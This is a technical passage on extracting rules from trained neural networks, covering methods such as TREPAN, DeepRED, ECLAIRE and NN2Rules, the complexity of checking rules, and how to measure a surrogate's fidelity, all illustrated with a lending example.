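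Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, gives a small example in which the weights yield exact rules. With the lender's inputs in place of his abstract ones, the network is a single unit with five yes/no inputs:

| Input | Weight |
|---|---|
| $x_1$: two or more missed payments | 6 |
| $x_2$: debt above 40% of income | 4 |
| $x_3$: income below 30,000 | 4 |
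| $x_4$: age under 30 | 0 |
| $x_5$: more than five years in the job | −4 |

The unit adds up the weights of the inputs that are true and refuses the applicant if the sum exceeds 9. Someone with missed payments and high debt who has not been in the job for more than five years reaches 10. Only $x_5$ has a negative weight, so nothing else about this applicant can lower the sum, and the unit refuses everyone who meets these three conditions. Without the condition on the job, the sum could fall to 6, so the rule would cover some people whom the unit approves.

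Two more rules lead to refusal. One covers people with missed payments, high debt and a low income, and the other covers people with missed payments, a low income and at most five years in the job. Anyone not covered by any of the three rules gets a loan.

The computation needed to search for such rules grows quickly with the number of inputs. Each input can appear in a rule as it is, appear negated or be absent, so $n$ yes/no inputs allow $3^n$ conjunctions, or 243 for five inputs and about 3.5 billion for 20. The signs of the weights reduce the number to $2^n$, or about a million for 20 inputs, because an input with a negative weight can help to guarantee a refusal only when it is false. Early methods also capped the number of conditions per rule. With at most three conditions, 20 inputs allow 9,921 conjunctions even if the signs are ignored, but some networks have no valid rules that short.

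For a network with a hidden layer, decompositional methods repeat the search for every unit and then chain the resulting rules. Most assume that each hidden unit is practically either on or off. The lender's 16 units use tanh and can take any value between −1 and 1, so a rule about a unit being "on" may leave out much of what the unit contributes. Craven notes that trained networks often use such intermediate values. Trained networks also tend to spread one meaningful feature over several units, and the rules for a single unit then mean little to a reader.

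### TREPAN: growing a tree with queries

TREPAN avoids these difficulties by ignoring the weights. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks*, designed it to build a decision tree from a network's outputs. It first replaces each training row's label with the network's predicted class. The rest is much like ordinary tree growing, with a few changes that use the network to label new inputs.

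An ordinary decision tree has fewer cases for each split as it grows deeper. If only 60 of the lender's applicants have two or more missed payments and an income below 30,000, the tree has to choose the next split from those 60 cases. TREPAN generates extra applicants who meet both conditions, gets the network's outputs for them, and considers at least 1,000 cases before it chooses the split. It draws each input separately from that input's distribution in the training data, subject to the conditions, so the generated applicants can be unrealistic, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years in the same job. The version in Craven's thesis uses a statistical test to decide whether to estimate new distributions for the cases at a node.

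TREPAN can also use m-of-n splits, which hold if at least $m$ of $n$ listed conditions hold, for example at least two of "two or more missed payments", "debt above 40% of income" and "less than two years in the job". Writing this example as conjunctions takes three rules with two conditions each, and a 5-of-10 split would take 252 rules with five conditions each. To build a split, TREPAN starts with the best single condition and adds others one at a time, either keeping $m$ or raising it by one, as long as each change separates the classes better. A rule ensemble can express "at least five of ten" without such splits, using ten single-condition rules of equal weight and a threshold on their sum.

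Finally, TREPAN chooses which part of the tree to extend next. For each node $n$ that it could still split, it calculates

$$\text{priority}(n) = \text{reach}(n) \times \big(1 - \text{fidelity}(n)\big),$$

where reach is the share of inputs that arrive at the node and fidelity is the tree's current agreement with the network on those inputs. A node with 40% of the inputs and 95% fidelity has a priority of 0.02. A node with only 10% of the inputs but 70% fidelity has a priority of 0.03, so TREPAN splits it first. It stops splitting a node once it is 95% certain that at least 95% of the inputs there get the same class. In Craven and Shavlik's experiments it also stopped when the whole tree had 15 internal nodes, the size of a complete tree four levels deep.

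They tested TREPAN on four data sets, using networks with at most one hidden layer, and compared the trees with those that the standard algorithm C4.5 grew from the recorded outcomes:

| Data set | Rows | Inputs | Fidelity | TREPAN: splits | TREPAN: conditions | C4.5: splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 303 | 13 | 94.1% | 11.8 | 20.8 | 17.5 |
| Promoters (DNA) | 468 | 57 | 85.7% | 9.2 | 23.8 | 11.2 |
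| Protein coding (DNA) | 20,000 | 64 | 92.4% | 10.0 | 36.0 | 155.0 |
| Congressional voting | 435 | 15 | 95.9% | 11.2 | 20.8 | 20.1 |

A tree with about ten splits matched the network's predicted class on 86% to 96% of held-out cases. The trees also predicted the actual outcomes better than C4.5's trees on all four data sets, though less well than the networks.

In his thesis, Craven raised the limit to 31 splits and the minimum number of cases per split to 10,000, among other changes. Fidelity rose on all four data sets. On the promoters data set, it rose from 85.7% to 89.1%, but the average number of splits also rose from 9.2 to 11.7, and the number of conditions in them from 23.8 to 105.5. One m-of-n split can list many conditions, so a limit on the number of splits does not guarantee a tree that people can read.

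TREPAN worked well on larger models. Craven applied it to ensembles of 20 networks that diagnosed faults in telephone lines, with an average of 10,839 weights and biases in total. The trees had an average of 9.5 splits and 26.3 conditions and agreed with the ensembles on 89.3% of test cases. Because TREPAN uses only a model's answers to queries, it would work the same way on models other than neural networks.

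### Proving a rule for a whole region

If the lender's network rejects all of 10,000 randomly generated applicants with three missed payments, exceptions are probably rare but still possible. Validity interval analysis, which Thrun developed in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, can rule them out by proving that a network gives the same class to every input in a region, including those nobody has tested.

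The method gives each unit an interval in which its value must lie. For the inputs, the intervals are the conditions of the rule, such as a debt between 40% and 100% of income. For the output, the method assumes the opposite of what the rule predicts. It then passes these limits forwards and backwards through the layers, using linear programming to narrow each interval as far as the other intervals allow. If some interval becomes empty, no input that meets the rule's conditions can produce the opposite class, so the rule is true.

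Suppose a tiny network has one input $x$ between 0 and 1 and two hidden units,

$$h_1 = \sigma(4x-2), \qquad h_2 = \sigma(2-4x), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

and refuses an applicant whenever $h_1 + h_2 > 0.5$. The two units always add up to 1, so the network refuses everybody. Passing intervals forwards is not enough to prove this. Each unit lies between 0.12 and 0.88, so all that follows is that the sum lies between 0.24 and 1.76. Thrun's method assumes instead that $h_1 + h_2 \le 0.5$. Since $h_2$ is at least 0.12, $h_1$ can be at most 0.38, which requires $x$ to be at most 0.38. By the same argument, $h_2$ can be at most 0.38, which requires $x$ to be at least 0.62. No $x$ satisfies both, so the rule holds. With a threshold of 0.9 in place of 0.5, the contradiction appears only in the fourth round.

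A rule that passes this test is certainly true, but the method can miss other true rules because it analyses each layer of weights separately and so allows for combinations of unit values that no input could produce. The rules it finds may therefore be narrower than necessary.

Thrun tried the method on a network with five hidden units that modelled a five-joint robot arm, to find which joint angles keep the arm from hitting the table. He picked random positions that no earlier rule covered and expanded each one into a region for as long as he could still prove the rule. One rule has two conditions, on the second and third joints, and covers 17.1% of all positions. The first ten rules together covered 30.2% on average, 100 covered 47.8%, 1,000 covered 61.6% and 10,000 covered 84.4%. The regions get smaller near the boundary between safe and unsafe positions. Because that boundary is curved,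 no finite number of box-shaped regions can fill the space.

El Mekkaoui and colleagues classify this method as eclectic, while Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, classifies it as pedagogical. Its rules map inputs directly to outputs, as in a pedagogical method, but extracting them requires the network's weights.

### Going through a deep network layer by layer

*DeepRED*, by Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, extends the unit-by-unit approach to networks with several hidden layers. It passes the training rows through the network and records the value of every unit. It then grows a decision tree that predicts the network's class from the values in the last hidden layer. This tree might contain the rule "if unit 2 is above 0.5 and unit 1 is at most 0.6, refuse". For each of the two conditions, DeepRED grows another tree that predicts from the previous layer whether the condition holds. It repeats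 this layer by layer back to the inputs, then substitutes the rules into one another until they refer only to inputs.

DeepRED needs a lot of time and memory because of the substitution. If a rule has three conditions and each turns into ten rules about the layer below, there are $10^3 = 1{,}000$ combinations, and the next layer multiplies them again. DeepRED deletes contradictory rules and redundant conditions along the way, but in tests on five networks, Zilke and colleagues still had to abort 65 of 141 runs (46%) because they exceeded 10,000 megabytes of memory or 24 hours. For a network that recognized handwritten digits from 784 pixels, only four of 21 runs finished, all after pruning had removed some inputs.

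DeepRED's best result came from a network that Zilke and colleagues built by hand to compute parity (whether an odd or an even number of eight binary inputs are 1). From 150 of the 256 possible inputs, DeepRED extracted rules that matched the network perfectly, while a C4.5 tree fitted to the network's outputs on the same inputs did no better than chance. But the comparison did not use the main advantage of a pedagogical method, the ability to query the network. Labelling all 256 inputs that way would have been quick. The perfect list is also hard to read, because it has 128 rules with eight conditions each, and no shorter list of conjunctions can represent this function.

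Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, avoid the multiplication of rules with a method called ECLAIRE. For each hidden layer, ECLAIRE grows a tree that predicts the network's class from the values in that layer. For each rule in that tree, it then grows another tree that predicts from the inputs whether the whole rule holds, instead of handling each condition separately. If ten rules about the inputs describe when it holds, ECLAIRE adds ten rules to its list, not 1,000. It pools the rules from all the layers and predicts the class by majority vote. Its running time grows polynomially with the number of rows, while DeepRED's grows exponentially.

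They compared ECLAIRE with a version of DeepRED that uses a newer tree algorithm, C5.0, and with C5.0 rules fitted to the network's outputs alone. The table gives fidelity on held-out data, with the average number of rules in brackets:

| Task | Outputs alone | DeepRED | ECLAIRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR of two inputs, among ten | 53.0% (1) | 88.1% (9,150) | 91.4% (87) |
| Breast cancer, receptor subtype | 93.0% (22) | 92.3% (4,141) | 94.7% (48) |
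| Breast cancer, tissue subtype | 89.3% (13) | 89.3% (599) | 89.4% (30) |
| Particle physics, MAGIC | 85.4% (58) | 81.0% (5,143) | 87.4% (396) |
| Particle physics, MiniBooNE | 94.1% (151) | 86.4% (263) | 94.6% (1,485) |
| Letter recognition, 26 classes | 60.3% (468) | 4.1% (16,203) | 55.7% (1,219) |

ECLAIRE is clearly better than DeepRED, but the benefit of using the hidden layers is less clear. On the medical and physics tasks, ECLAIRE's fidelity was 0.1 to 2 percentage points higher than that of rules fitted to outputs alone, but it needed two to ten times as many rules. It did worse on the letters task, probably because with 26 classes few training rows satisfy any one intermediate rule.

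The exception is the XOR task, in which the answer depends on whether exactly one of two inputs is above 0.5. The rules fitted to outputs alone failed completely on it. Tree algorithms choose one split at a time, and neither input predicts the answer on its own, so no first split looks useful. RuleFit has the same weakness because it grows its trees in the same way, although its random subsamples give it more chances of finding the right first split by accident. The hidden layers help because the network has already combined the two inputs. As in the DeepRED study, though, the comparison method used only the existing rows and did not query the network further.

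ECLAIRE and DeepRED use the units' values, but both learn their rules from a sample of rows, so neither guarantees that a rule is right. When ECLAIRE used half of the training rows, extraction took about half as long and gave about half as many rules, but fidelity fell by no more than half a percentage point.

### An exact list

*NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) calculates rules from the network's weights alone and produces a list that agrees with the network on every possible input. It relies on the fact that a ReLU unit outputs its weighted sum when that sum is positive and zero otherwise, so for any given input the unit is either linear or off.

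Lal and Mithal illustrate the method with a network that classifies tomatoes as ripe or not from their colour (red or yellow) and size (small, medium or big). One hidden unit gives red a weight of 4, yellow 1, small 1, and medium and big 2 each, and then subtracts 5. For a yellow tomato, the sum is −3 or −2 depending on the size, so the unit is off. The condition "yellow" is enough to establish this, and the method does not have to check each size. For a red tomato, the sum is 0 if it is small and 1 otherwise. The second hidden unit behaves in the same way. The output is positive only if the two units add up to at least 1, so the network classifies a tomato as ripe if it is red and either medium or big.

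For each first-layer unit in a larger network, NN2Rules finds the combinations of input values that guarantee the unit is on and those that guarantee it is off. Within each combination, every unit is a known linear function of the inputs, so the method can sum these functions using the next layer's weights and repeat the search there, until it reaches the output.

NN2Rules requires each input to have a fixed set of values so that the number of combinations is finite. An analyst has to sort numeric inputs such as income into bins before training the network, and Lal and Mithal used three bins for each. A lender whose network takes exact incomes would have to train a different network to use NN2Rules. The method also handles only two classes, and the networks in the experiments were small, with two hidden layers of six and three units.

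Even so, the lists were long. Lal and Mithal counted the rules for the positive class and then kept only those that held for at least one training row:

| Data set | Rules in exact list | Rules kept | Fidelity of kept rules | Fidelity of a tree fitted to outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 94.9% |
| Contraception | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.6% |
| Nursery admission | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 98.4% |
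| Car acceptability | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 95.1% |

On the income data, 96% of the rules apply to nobody in the training data, and deleting them lowers fidelity on test cases by less than one percentage point. The exact list is so long because it must match the network even for people who may not exist. On the car data, deleting 19 of the 182 rules lowers fidelity by 5.5 points, and the remaining 163 match the network slightly less closely than the tree does. The loss is larger on cases that the network gets wrong.

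The tree that Lal and Mithal call TREPAN is a simplified version that uses only the training rows and generates no queries. The exact lists are also long partly because NN2Rules saves time by always considering the inputs in the same order. A rule about the fifth input must therefore mention the first four, which splits what could be one general rule into many narrow ones. A better search might produce shorter lists that are still exact, although nobody knows how much shorter.

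### How hard it is to check a rule

Checking a given rule sounds easier than finding one. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, analysed how hard it is in the worst case. In his definition, a rule consists of a condition $\varphi$ on the inputs and a condition $\psi$ on the output, and it holds for the network $f$ if

$$\varphi(x) \Rightarrow \psi(f(x)) \quad \text{for every input } x.$$

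For ReLU networks, deciding whether every applicant who meets a rule's condition gets the output the rule predicts is co-NP-complete. A problem is in the class co-NP if every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Here, the proof is an applicant who meets the condition but gets a different output. Co-NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and no algorithm can solve them quickly in all cases unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The result also covers Boolean networks, which have only yes/no inputs and on/off units with weights of −1, 0 or 1.

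Wurm proves that checking rules is hard by turning 3SAT, a logic puzzle, into a network. The puzzle is to find true/false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". He constructs a ReLU network whose output, for inputs between 0 and 1, reaches 1 only if the inputs correspond to a solution. The rule "for inputs between 0 and 1, the output stays below 1" is then true exactly when the puzzle has no solution. Any fast method for checking rules could therefore be used to solve every 3SAT puzzle quickly.

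One of the lender's audit questions was whether a higher income ever raises the predicted risk. Under a closely related rule, if the network approves someone, it also approves anybody with a higher income and otherwise identical inputs. Wurm calls such statements monotonicity rules, and checking them for ReLU networks is also co-NP-complete. Deciding whether a set of rules is free of contradictions is co-NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as anything in co-NP, and so is deciding whether the set fixes the output for every input. Zhou cites a proof by Golea that extracting rules is NP-hard in many cases, whether from a trained network or directly from data.

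These results concern the worst case as networks grow, and a small network may be easy to check. Once the on/off state of every ReLU unit is fixed, the network is linear, and a linear program can quickly search for an exception to the rule. If the lender's 16 units were ReLU units, a computer could easily go through all the on/off patterns, of which there would be at most $2^{16} = 65{,}536$. With 100 units there would be up to about $10^{30}$. Practical methods must therefore exploit the structure of the particular network or, like Thrun's, sometimes fail to confirm a true rule.

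A rule about single applicants can state that everyone who meets its conditions gets a score in a certain range. Wurm also shows that a finite, consistent set of such rules can completely determine the output of a ReLU network with numeric inputs only if that output is the same everywhere, because the rules cannot compare one applicant's score with another's. Monotonicity rules make such comparisons, but they can't determine the output on their own, since every constant function obeys all of them. Wurm leaves open whether a mixture of both kinds could determine an output that varies. The theorem applies to scores, not decisions. A finite list of rules could reproduce a ReLU network's decisions exactly if the conditions could use weighted sums of inputs, but the list might be enormous. The theorem doesn't apply to NN2Rules because its inputs have only finitely many values.

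### Exactness, length and network size

None of these methods produces a short and exact list for a large network. The exact lists come from networks with nine hidden units and contain 182 to 12,802 rules. Thrun proved 10,000 rules for a network with five hidden units, but they leave 15.6% of the robot arm's positions uncovered. TREPAN used fewer than ten splits to describe ensembles with thousands of weights, but it was wrong about one case in ten.

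For methods that use only outputs, the difficulty of extracting rules depends on the function the network computes and the form of the rules, and hardly at all on the number of weights. A large network may compute a simple function, but describing even a small network that computes the parity of eight binary inputs takes 128 conjunctions.

An auditor can combine the two approaches. Thrun suggests using a conventional learning method to propose rules and then trying to prove that they hold for the network. A rule from a weighted list has to be reworded first, because "+1.4 on the log-odds" does not determine any applicant's outcome. In the lender's three-rule surrogate, everyone with two or more missed payments and debt above 40% of income scores at least $-2.5 + 1.4 = -1.1$, since the only rule with a negative weight requires a low debt. That is above the cut-off of −1.39, so the surrogate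 refuses all of them. The auditor can then try to prove that the network does too. Thrun's method works with tanh units, and a proof would cover every such applicant, real or hypothetical. If the proof fails, either there are exceptions or the intervals were too wide, and the auditor has to search for such an applicant whom the network approves.

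## What fidelity measures, and on which inputs

The fidelity figures quoted for TREPAN, ECLAIRE and NN2Rules are all percentages of cases that the rules and the network assign to the same class. If the network assigns 95% of cases to one class, a surrogate that always predicts that class has 95% fidelity. Measures that compare scores or rankings fail in other ways, and the result of every measure depends on which inputs the analyst tests.

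### Agreement between decisions

For $N$ inputs, the share of equal classes is

$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\operatorname{class}_f(x_i) = \operatorname{class}_g(x_i)\big],$$

where each term is 1 if the two models choose the same class and 0 otherwise. Suppose the lender's network refuses 500 of 10,000 past applicants. A surrogate that refuses nobody agrees with the network about the other 9,500, so its fidelity is 95%.

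Cohen's kappa, a standard correction for chance, takes account of the agreement $A_e$ that two models with these refusal rates would reach if they chose whom to refuse independently:

$$\kappa = \frac{A - A_e}{1 - A_e}.$$

For the surrogate that refuses nobody, $A_e$ is also 95%, so kappa is zero. Another surrogate might refuse 500 people, 300 of whom the network also refuses. Its fidelity is 96%, only one point higher, but its kappa is 0.58. The agreement needed to reach a given kappa depends on the refusal rate. A kappa of 0.8 requires 98.1% agreement if both models refuse 5% of applicants, but only 90% if both refuse half.

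Two surrogates with 95% fidelity can also disagree with each other about 10% of applicants, if they differ from the network on different people. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* reports 2026 experiments on copies of networks trained on tabular data, in which some pairs of high-fidelity copies disagreed about up to 10% of individuals. The copies were networks with 1,000 hidden units, but the same arithmetic applies to rule ensembles. The explanation an applicant gets may therefore depend on which surrogate the lender published.

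### Differences between scores

Decisions conceal the size of a disagreement. If the network puts an applicant's risk at 21%, a surrogate that says 19% counts as wrong, just like one that says 2%. The mean absolute difference between the predicted probabilities of default takes the size into account:

$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|p_f(x_i) - p_g(x_i)\big|.$$

With two classes, the mean absolute difference in predicted probability equals the average total variation distance. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) uses this distance to compare a copied model's probabilities with the original's. A low average can hide a serious failure. Suppose the network approves 9,500 applicants and refuses 500, whose risk it puts at 40%. If the surrogate is off by one percentage point for the approved applicants and puts the refused applicants'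 risk at 15%, the mean difference is only 2.2 points, yet the surrogate approves everyone the network refuses.

For scores, many analysts report $R^2$, the share of the variation in the network's scores that the surrogate reproduces:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \big(f(x_i) - g(x_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i \big(f(x_i) - \bar{f}\,\big)^2}.$$

Here $\bar{f}$ is the network's average score. If the network's log-odds have a standard deviation of 1.5, an $R^2$ of 0.95 corresponds to a typical error of 0.34. For an applicant exactly at the lender's 20% cut-off, that error moves the predicted risk to 15% or 26%, enough to change the decision.

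$R^2$ also depends on how much the scores vary. Among applicants whose log-odds have a standard deviation of only 0.5, the same typical error gives a much lower $R^2$ of 0.55, even though the surrogate is no further from the network.

Fidelity also depends on the scale used to compare predictions. Squared error in log-odds exaggerates differences between tiny risks. For classification, *ExplainReduce* (2025) uses the squared Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the probabilities. With this measure, the loss for predicting a risk of 25% instead of 15% is about 34 times the loss for predicting 0.01% instead of 0.1%. *ExplainReduce* calls the average loss "fidelity", so lower fidelity is better there, contrary to the usual convention.

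### Agreement in ranking

A lender with a fixed budget might want to know only who is riskier than whom. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *RuDi*, a method for fitting weighted rules to models of user behaviour, measure fidelity as the share of ordered pairs that both models rank the same way:

$$\frac{1}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \mathbb{1}\Big[\,\mathbb{1}[f(x_i) > f(x_j)] = \mathbb{1}[g(x_i) > g(x_j)]\,\Big].$$

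A surrogate that gives everybody the same score gets 0.5 if the network's scores are all different, so 0.75 is only halfway between no information and a perfect ranking. Ties are common when there are few rules. The lender's three rules can produce only six different scores instead of eight, because nobody's debt can be both above 40% of income and at or below 20%.

A surrogate can rank applicants exactly as the network does and still make different decisions. If it adds 1 to each of the network's log-odds scores, the order stays the same, but with the cut-off still at 20%, the surrogate refuses everyone whose risk the network estimates at above 8.4%. The ordinary correlation coefficient doesn't detect this error either. When the network refuses 5% of applicants, about 90% of all pairs consist of two approved applicants, whose order doesn't affect any decision.

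An analyst can guard against these failures by requiring several measures at once. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) accepts a simple rule as a faithful surrogate for a large pretrained model only if the correlation between their probabilities is at least 0.85, kappa is at least 0.8 and the rule's accuracy is within three points of the model's. The rule must also pass a test of internal fidelity, which involves intervening on the model itself. The correlation, kappa and accuracy gap are averaged over 49 data sets, so a rule could meet all three thresholds and still be a poor surrogate on a few of the data sets.

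### Past applicants, random inputs and selected cases

Each of these measures is an average over a set of inputs. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) therefore defines fidelity relative to a chosen input distribution and similarity measure. Only a copy that gives the same output as the network on every possible input has perfect fidelity for every choice of distribution and similarity measure.

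Tramèr and colleagues measure disagreement both on a test set, which resembles the data the model was built for, and on inputs drawn uniformly from the whole range of possible values. The results can differ widely. Suppose 4% of the lender's past applicants have two or more missed payments and debt above 40% of income, and the surrogate disagrees with the model on a quarter of them and on nobody else. Its fidelity on past applicants is 99%. If the analyst instead draws missed payments evenly from 0 to 9 and debt evenly from 0% to 100% of income, 48% of the invented applicants fall into that group. With the same disagreement rate there, fidelity drops to 88%.

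The two figures are equally correct. The 99% better predicts how often the surrogate will match the network's decisions on next month's applicants, provided they resemble past applicants. The 88% gives more weight to unusual applicants, including some who could not exist. An auditor who wants to know how the network treats people in serious debt needs the 75% fidelity for that group rather than either average.

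Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?*, lists three possible bases for measuring fidelity: such selected cases, the situations that the original model encounters, and those that the copy would encounter if it made the decisions. Bewley studies agents, whose actions affect what they face next. In one of his examples, large decision trees copied car-driving policies with more than 99.9% accuracy on unseen test data, but medium-sized trees were about twice as effective at avoiding crashes. Small errors had presumably taken the large trees into situations that the original policies rarely met. A lender that only reads its surrogate does not have this problem, but one that lets the surrogate make decisions might, if applicants learn the published rules and adapt to them.

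Random queries may also miss rare behaviour. Jagielski and colleagues prove that some two-layer networks of width $3k$ return a nonzero value on at most one in $p^k$ inputs, where $p$ is the number of values each input feature can take. With 256 values per feature and a width of nine, that is at most one input in about 16.8 million. A surrogate that always returns zero would almost certainly match such a network on all of 10,000 random queries. The analyst could then conclude with 95% confidence that the two disagree on less than about 0.03% of inputs from that distribution, but not that they are the same function.

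### Inputs unlike the training data

A surrogate's fidelity may change when the population does. *Faithful to What?* tested this on California house prices with three models: a network, a linear surrogate fitted to the network's predictions, and a linear baseline fitted to the actual prices. The network trained only on the middle 80% of the income distribution. The paper then measured fidelity, as $R^2$, within that range and in the two tails that training had left out:

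| Part of the income distribution | Fidelity ($R^2$) | Network's error on prices | Surrogate's error on prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

The paper attributes the drop in $R^2$ in the low-income tail to highly nonlinear behaviour of the network there. That may be right, but $R^2$ also falls when the network's predictions vary less, as they may well do among the poorest tenth. The surrogate's error on prices exceeded the network's by 0.128 in that tail, compared with 0.199 in the middle, so the surrogate may not have been further from the network in the tail. Reporting the average difference between the two models' predictions alongside $R^2$ would show whether it was.

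The surrogates in this paper are linear models, so the exact figures do not apply to rule ensembles. In another of its tests, a network learned the curve $x \sin x$ for $x$ between −4 and 4, and the linear surrogate had an $R^2$ of −0.01. The curve is symmetric about zero, so the best straight line is flat. Two rules, one for $x$ above 3 and one for $x$ below −3, would explain about 64% of the curve's variance if $x$ is spread evenly. Low fidelity can therefore result simply from choosing the wrong kind of surrogate.

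### When fidelity and accuracy conflict

In the high-income tail, the surrogate predicted prices better than the network it approximated. On medical insurance costs, the linear surrogate predicted worse than the network. It had an $R^2$ of 0.92 with the network but only 0.67 with the actual costs, compared with 0.87 for the network. A linear model fitted directly to the costs also predicted them better than the surrogate, with an $R^2$ of 0.78.

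The size of that gap is uncertain. If both linear models were least-squares fits tested on their own training rows, the 0.11 gap could come only from a linear pattern in the network's errors. Correcting that pattern would raise the network's score from 0.87 to 0.98, which seems implausibly high for medical costs. Part of the gap probably comes from chance differences between training and test rows, and the paper gives only one figure per model.

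Zhou argued in 2004 that a conflict between fidelity and accuracy is unavoidable whenever the network makes mistakes. Suppose an analyst adds a test case that the network gets wrong, and can adjust the rules for it. Making the rules copy the network's answer lowers their accuracy, while making them give the right answer lowers their fidelity.

With two classes, the trade-off is exact. Let $a$ be the network's accuracy, $\phi_c$ the surrogate's fidelity on cases the network gets right, and $\phi_w$ its fidelity on the network's mistakes. A surrogate that departs from the network on a mistake must be right, so

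$$\text{fidelity} = a\,\phi_c + (1-a)\,\phi_w, \qquad \text{accuracy} = a\,\phi_c + (1-a)(1-\phi_w).$$

Suppose the lender's network is right about 9,000 of 10,000 applicants, and two surrogates each match 95% of those correct decisions. The first also copies 800 of the network's 1,000 mistakes, which gives it a fidelity of 93.5% and an accuracy of 87.5%. The second copies only 200 of the mistakes, so its fidelity is 87.5% and its accuracy is 93.5%. The second surrogate is more accurate than the network, but an auditor who relied on it would miss most of the network's mistakes.

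Zhou concludes that analysts should choose a goal. They should drop fidelity as a criterion if they want an accurate, readable model and use the network only as a tool for building one, and drop accuracy if they want to understand the network. Bewley agrees that there is no coherent compromise between the two.

The formulas also show that the conflict between fidelity and accuracy is limited. Raising $\phi_c$ improves both, and the two can never differ by more than the network's error rate. A poor surrogate of an accurate network can usually improve a lot on both. A list with perfect fidelity, such as the exact ones that Lal and Mithal extract, has the same accuracy as the network.

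Accuracy is still worth reporting for an audit, because it reveals how well the surrogate copies mistakes. Rearranging the formulas gives

$$\phi_w = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\text{fidelity} - \text{accuracy}}{1-a}\right).$$

*Well-Calibrated Rule Extractors* (Johansson, Löfström and Ståhl, 2022) fitted decision trees to networks on 25 two-class data sets. The networks had an average accuracy of 80.6%, and the trees averaged 77.9% accuracy and 88.3% fidelity. These averages imply that the trees matched about 91% of the networks' correct predictions but only 77% of their mistakes. Many mistakes probably lie close to the boundary between the classes, where a simple tree is most likely to differ from the network. An auditor looking for faults should therefore expect the surrogate to miss more of them than its overall fidelity suggests.

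### Fidelity for one rule or one group

A single fidelity figure for the whole surrogate does not help a reader decide which rules to trust. In *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets*, Yuan, Barr and colleagues (2022) measure each rule separately. Each rule predicts a class, and its fidelity is the share of the cases it covers that the model puts in that class. Its coverage is the same as its support. If the rule "two or more missed payments, and debt above 40% of income: refuse" covers 400 of the lender's applicants and the network refuses 380 of them, the rule has 95% fidelity and 4% coverage.

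These figures also need a baseline. If the network approves 95% of all applicants, the rule "approve applicants aged over 30" could easily have 95% fidelity even if age has no effect. But the rule for refusals picks out a group whose refusal rate is 19 times the average.

A set of rules with high fidelity may also cover only part of the data, so Yuan and colleagues report the coverage of the whole set. Their algorithm stops adding rules once no remaining rule covers at least another 0.5% of the cases that the candidate rules can reach. With 10,000 applicants, groups of fewer than about 50 may therefore get no rule.

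A rule in a weighted list, such as $r_1$, does not make a prediction by itself, but the analyst can calculate the whole surrogate's fidelity among the applicants who satisfy the rule.

The same calculation works for groups of people. Suppose the surrogate disagrees with the network about all 300 applicants over 70 and about nobody else. Its overall fidelity is 97%, but its fidelity for that group is zero. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proposes two ways to summarize such gaps. The first is the largest shortfall of any group from the overall average, which is 97 points here. The second is the average difference between pairs of groups. If the lender divides applicants into five age groups, with the over-70s as one of them, four of the ten pairs differ, each by 100 points, so the average is 40 points. The shortfall is the better measure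 for an auditor worried about the worst-treated group.

Balagopalan and colleagues applied both measures to four tabular data sets (income, bar exams, deaths in intensive care and reoffending), using two types of model and four explanation methods. Fidelity differed by up to 7% between groups and was up to 21% below the average for disadvantaged groups. Balancing or reweighting the groups while fitting the explanations narrowed the gaps in some settings but did not close them. Such gaps also distort any disparity between groups that an auditor measures on the surrogate instead of the network.

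### Calibrated fidelity for each leaf

A decision tree fitted to a network's classes comes with an estimate of fidelity for each leaf. If the network refuses 38 of the 40 training cases in a leaf, the estimate is 95%. These estimates tend to be too high because the algorithm chose its splits to make the leaves uniform on the same cases. In experiments by Johansson and colleagues, the estimates were six percentage points too high on average. On a data set of sonar signals, the fidelity estimated from the leaves was about 91%, but the actual fidelity was 72%.

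Johansson and colleagues correct the estimates with cases that the tree has not seen, using a method called Venn-Abers prediction. To estimate how likely the network is to refuse a new applicant, it adds the applicant to the fresh cases twice, once as a refusal and once as an approval, and so gets two estimates. It also smooths the results across leaves. Without that step, a leaf with $n$ fresh cases, of which the network refuses $k$, would get the interval

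$$\left[\frac{k}{n+1},\; \frac{k+1}{n+1}\right].$$

With 38 refusals in 40 cases, the interval runs from 93% to 95%. With four in five, it runs from 67% to 83%.

Johansson and colleagues demonstrated the method on a network with five hidden layers that predicts whether a molecule blocks a particular liver enzyme. One leaf of the tree covers molecules that dissolve easily in water and predicts that they do not block the enzyme, with a fidelity between 96.1% and 100%. Another leaf, which they label "indecisive", has a fidelity interval from 45.1% to 65.6%. The tree captures no simple pattern there, although the network may still have one. Across the 25 data sets, calibration turned an average overestimate of six points into a slight underestimate, and the measured fidelity fell within the average interval on every data set.

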